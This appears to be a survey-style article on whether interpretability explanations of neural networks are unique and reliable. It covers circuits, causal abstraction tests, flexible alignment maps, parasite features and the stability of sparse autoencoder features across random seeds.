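A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that supposedly carries out some computation. The usual way to test a circuit is to remove everything else and measure the share of inputs on which the output changes, called the circuit error.

For example, suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. It has four hidden units:

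$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad c = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad d = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

It outputs 1 if $(a - 2b + c + d)/2$ is above 0.25.

| Input | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $(a-2b)/2$ | $(c+d)/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

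Units $a$ and $b$ together compute XOR on their own, as "at least one input but not both". Units $c$ and $d$ together also compute it on their own, as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both circuits have zero error, but they share no hidden units and use different algorithms.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test that compares the network with an algorithm by intervening on both. The tester runs the network on a base input and a source input, then replaces the activations that supposedly encode one of the algorithm's variables in the base run with those from the source run. The tester makes the same swap in the algorithm and checks whether the two outputs match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce a match.

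In the example, both two-unit accounts fail this test. If the tester copies $c = 0$ from input (0, 0) into the run on (1, 0), the account based on $c$ and $d$ predicts an output of 0, but the network still outputs 1 because $a$ keeps the total at 0.5. Copying $a = 0$ instead refutes the other account in the same way.

### Counting the explanations of one small network

Swaps can therefore rule out explanations that deletion allows. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such criteria leave only one explanation. They trained networks small enough to list the candidates and tried two search strategies:

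- **Where-then-what:** find every circuit with zero error, then look for ways to interpret its units as logic gates.
- **What-then-where:** start with an algorithm, then look for groups of units that behave like its variables when swapped.

The main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units. It contained 85 circuits with zero error, which had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The test of the other strategy covered only two algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, in a combined 159 different places.

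One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because a unit's activations can be divided in more than one way. Unit $a$ above takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Dividing them between 0 and 1 makes the unit an OR gate, and dividing them between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. The combinations multiply when there are several such units, although later units rule some of them out.

In these counts, Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they give different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different units, though a different algorithm is a more serious disagreement. Some of the circuits may also be redundant parts of a larger mechanism, like the two pairs of units in the four-unit example.

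As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

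Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem, because several were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also question whether one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

In larger networks, a variable is often spread over many units. Researchers therefore transform the activations $h$ with a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, before making the swap. If $S$ is the set of transformed coordinates that supposedly holds the variable, the new activations are

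$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{source}})_S,\; \phi(h_{\text{base}})_{\bar S}\big)$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of remaining coordinates. A method called distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's. Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to rotations or other linear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions:

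1. The possible inputs are countable.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer.
4. The network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition explains why this is possible. If every input leaves a unique pattern of activations, the map can determine the input from the pattern and compute the correct value of the algorithm's variable. After the swap, it can set the activations to ones that produce the required output, so the map itself is carrying out the algorithm.

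Their experiments suggest this is a practical problem. In one task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and decides whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With a flexible map, the algorithm that checks each pair for equality separately reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

In another task, a language model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The flexible map gave a nearly perfect fit for untrained models from Pythia, a family of open language models. It also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that cannot do the task. Linear maps gave a nearly perfect fit only when the model was fully trained.

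In practice, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. IIA stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that copies the first vector. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. The proof also does not guarantee that anyone can learn a suitable map from limited data. But the high scores came from held-out examples, so the maps had not just memorised their training cases.

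Restricting the map to linear functions helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that even linear maps can find mechanisms that do not exist. Its thought experiment adds a unit that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

Suppose the gender unit is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". The verb direction is −1 for both because both subjects are singular, and a positive value there would produce "are". A rotation of 45 degrees gives a coordinate proportional to the sum of the two values, which is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's changes the verb direction from −1 to 1, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The subject's gender appears to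 control the verb, although the model never uses gender.

Changing only the gender unit would expose the error, because it would have no effect. In a real model, the tester would first have to separate the direction that records gender from the one that controls the verb. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found such "parasite features" in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

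### Which scores detect a wrong account

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested over thirty scores on ten systems whose correct explanations are known. The systems include a gas, a predator–prey simulation, electronic circuits, a classic microprocessor and a transformer compiled from a written program. For each system, they built correct and incorrect explanations and checked whether each score distinguished between them.

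Their own score, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is the average difference between what the explanation predicts under an intervention and what the system does:

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\mu}\Big[D\big(Y_{\text{explanation}}(\nu),\; \tau(Y_{\text{system}}(\mu))\big)\Big]$$

Here $\nu$ is an intervention on the explanation, $\mu$ is the matching intervention on the system, $\tau$ translates the system's state into the explanation's variables, and $D$ measures the difference. CAE also overwrites the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. In the XOR example, the account based on $a$ and $b$ fails because it implies that $c$ and $d$ don't matter, yet setting $c$ to 1 on input (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

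Only causal scores reliably separated good explanations from bad ones across the benchmark. The table shows how many of six deliberately subtle errors each causal score detected.

| Score | Errors detected |
|---|---|
| IIA | 2 of 6 |
| CAE without the test of omitted parts | 4 of 6 |
| CAE | 6 of 6 |

Scores based on observed outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content did not consistently detect the six errors, partly because the errors were designed to be invisible in ordinary behaviour or to appear only under particular interventions. Comparing the causal scores with one another is more informative, because they all use interventions.

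For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a bad explanation almost every time, although the gas needed more. The number depends on how often the explanation is wrong. If it fails on a share $p$ of interventions and one failure is enough to expose it, a 95% chance of detection requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Exposing an explanation that is wrong 1% of the time takes about 300 random interventions, and a test with 30 would miss the error 74% of the time. Rare exceptions may be the cases that matter most for safety.

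None of the ten systems is a trained neural network, and Méloux and colleagues built the translations $\tau$ by hand. They acknowledge that a bad explanation can pass CAE if someone designs a complicated translation for it. CAE also gives no basis for choosing between two explanations that both predict every intervention correctly.

### Circuits in language models

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for multiple explanations in pretrained language models. The models answered questions that require two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question. This made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent, in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while doing the same with random neurons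 never had this effect.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

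Deletion can mislead here too. In an experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons provided a nearly constant signal that the model needed, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital.

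Multiple circuits are less of a concern if they all perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports such a case in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where searches on different samples of inputs found circuits with different parts but interchangeable functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Researchers who find a second circuit therefore need to test whether it performs the same computation as the first.

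### Features that change with the random seed

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes circuits of neurons hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to split the first network's activations into more meaningful features. For an activation vector $x$, it computes feature strengths $f$ and a reconstruction $\hat x$:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

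Training makes $\hat x$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the original network's activations, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate its feature.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

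Autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Those trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Retrained networks can have different explanations because they work differently, which is why ReCo allows maps to differ when two copies make different predictions. Here, both autoencoders explain the same network, so their disagreement is a failure of repeatability, the weakest kind of consistency. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activations, not a complete list of the features it uses.

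### The case for consistent features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw the opposite lesson and propose making consistency a goal. If features change with every run, researchers have to interpret them again each time and cannot easily reproduce one another's circuits. Their score, PW-MCC, is the average similarity of the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ between two autoencoders with $d$ features each:

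$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|\langle a_i,\, a'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)}\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the decoder directions of the two autoencoders. On artificial data, Song and colleagues could also compare the learned features with the true ones. The table shows the results for TopK autoencoders.

| Data | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features |
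|---|---|---|
| Artificial, autoencoder has the correct number of features | about 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Artificial, twice as many features as needed | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Artificial, a tenth as many as needed | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-160M activations | 0.80 | Unknown |

A score of 0.80 is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model. If 42% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, PW-MCC would be 0.71. Song and colleagues also examined a different layer, used half as many features and chose the settings that gave the most consistent results.

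PW-MCC needs a random baseline, as contrastivity does. The artificial test with the correct number of features used only 16 features in eight dimensions, where two sets of 16 random directions would score roughly 0.6. A standard autoencoder's similarity of 0.63 to the true features was therefore hardly better than chance, while the TopK autoencoder's 0.97 was much better. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so random directions would score below 0.2, and chance cannot explain the score of 0.80 there.

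The row with too many features shows that inconsistent features can still be accurate. When several learned features match one true feature about equally well, the features from two runs can pair up differently even though both runs describe the data correctly. Rare features are also less stable. In Pythia, the average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest. Requiring features to recur could therefore discard a rare feature that matters.

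Later results suggest that much of the instability is systematic. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 64% of features were stable across seeds with $k = 64$ and 56% with $k = 128$, but almost none with $k = 256$. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would recur, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time.

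According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), autoencoders trained with different seeds can also recover the same subspace while finding different features within it. For example, one autoencoder might describe a plane with the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and another might describe the same plane with that pair rotated by 45 degrees. The best pairing of their directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.71. Only the plane recurs in this case, so labels for the individual directions may be arbitrary.

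### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Consistent features could also come from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using the same kind of weight randomisation test that some image explainers had failed. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on versions of those models with random weights.

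A language model scored each feature by describing it from examples and then using the description to judge whether words in new examples activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. They fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector.

A random network still assigns the same starting vector to "lion" every time the word appears, and its layers may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. The resulting feature can be accurately described as "the word lion", although the network has learned nothing about lions.

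Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each feature's activity spread across words. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a greater variety of words, as features for abstract concepts would, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average description score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has succeeded on a trained model, not that autoencoders fail on such models.

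They did not measure whether the features of random networks recur across seeds. But the theorem Song and colleagues use to explain consistency requires only that the data have a sparse structure, not that the network has learned it. If a random network preserves the sparse structure of text, its features could recur too. Consistency scores should therefore be compared with those from a random network, just as image maps should.

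### What should count as a good explanation

Requiring a unique explanation makes most sense for claims about everything in a network. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and verify that the model will never lie. An autoencoder that misses features found by other runs cannot support such a claim. Uniqueness may be too strict a requirement for more limited claims. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions.

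An engineer who wants to know what a repair will do can accept any explanation that predicts the effects of interventions. But whether an explanation passes this test depends on which interventions the tester tries. A parasite feature predicts the effects of the swaps used to find it, and a flexible map can predict the effects of swaps even in a random network. The criterion is much stronger if the tester limits the map in advance, intervenes on the parts the explanation leaves out, and repeats the analysis on an untrained network.

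The engineer may not need to choose between the remaining explanations. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) proposes checking whether they all predict the same result for every permitted intervention. This resembles the method of Laberge and colleagues, which keeps only statements that every good model supports. Here the explanations are all of one network, so requiring them to agree does not bring in facts about other models. The guarantee covers only the listed explanations and permitted interventions.

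Recurrence across seeds is useful evidence that a feature is not an accident of one training run, but it does not show that the network uses the feature. A feature that does not recur may still be real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability across seeds and testing each feature by intervention. Removing the feature should remove the corresponding concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect other concepts.
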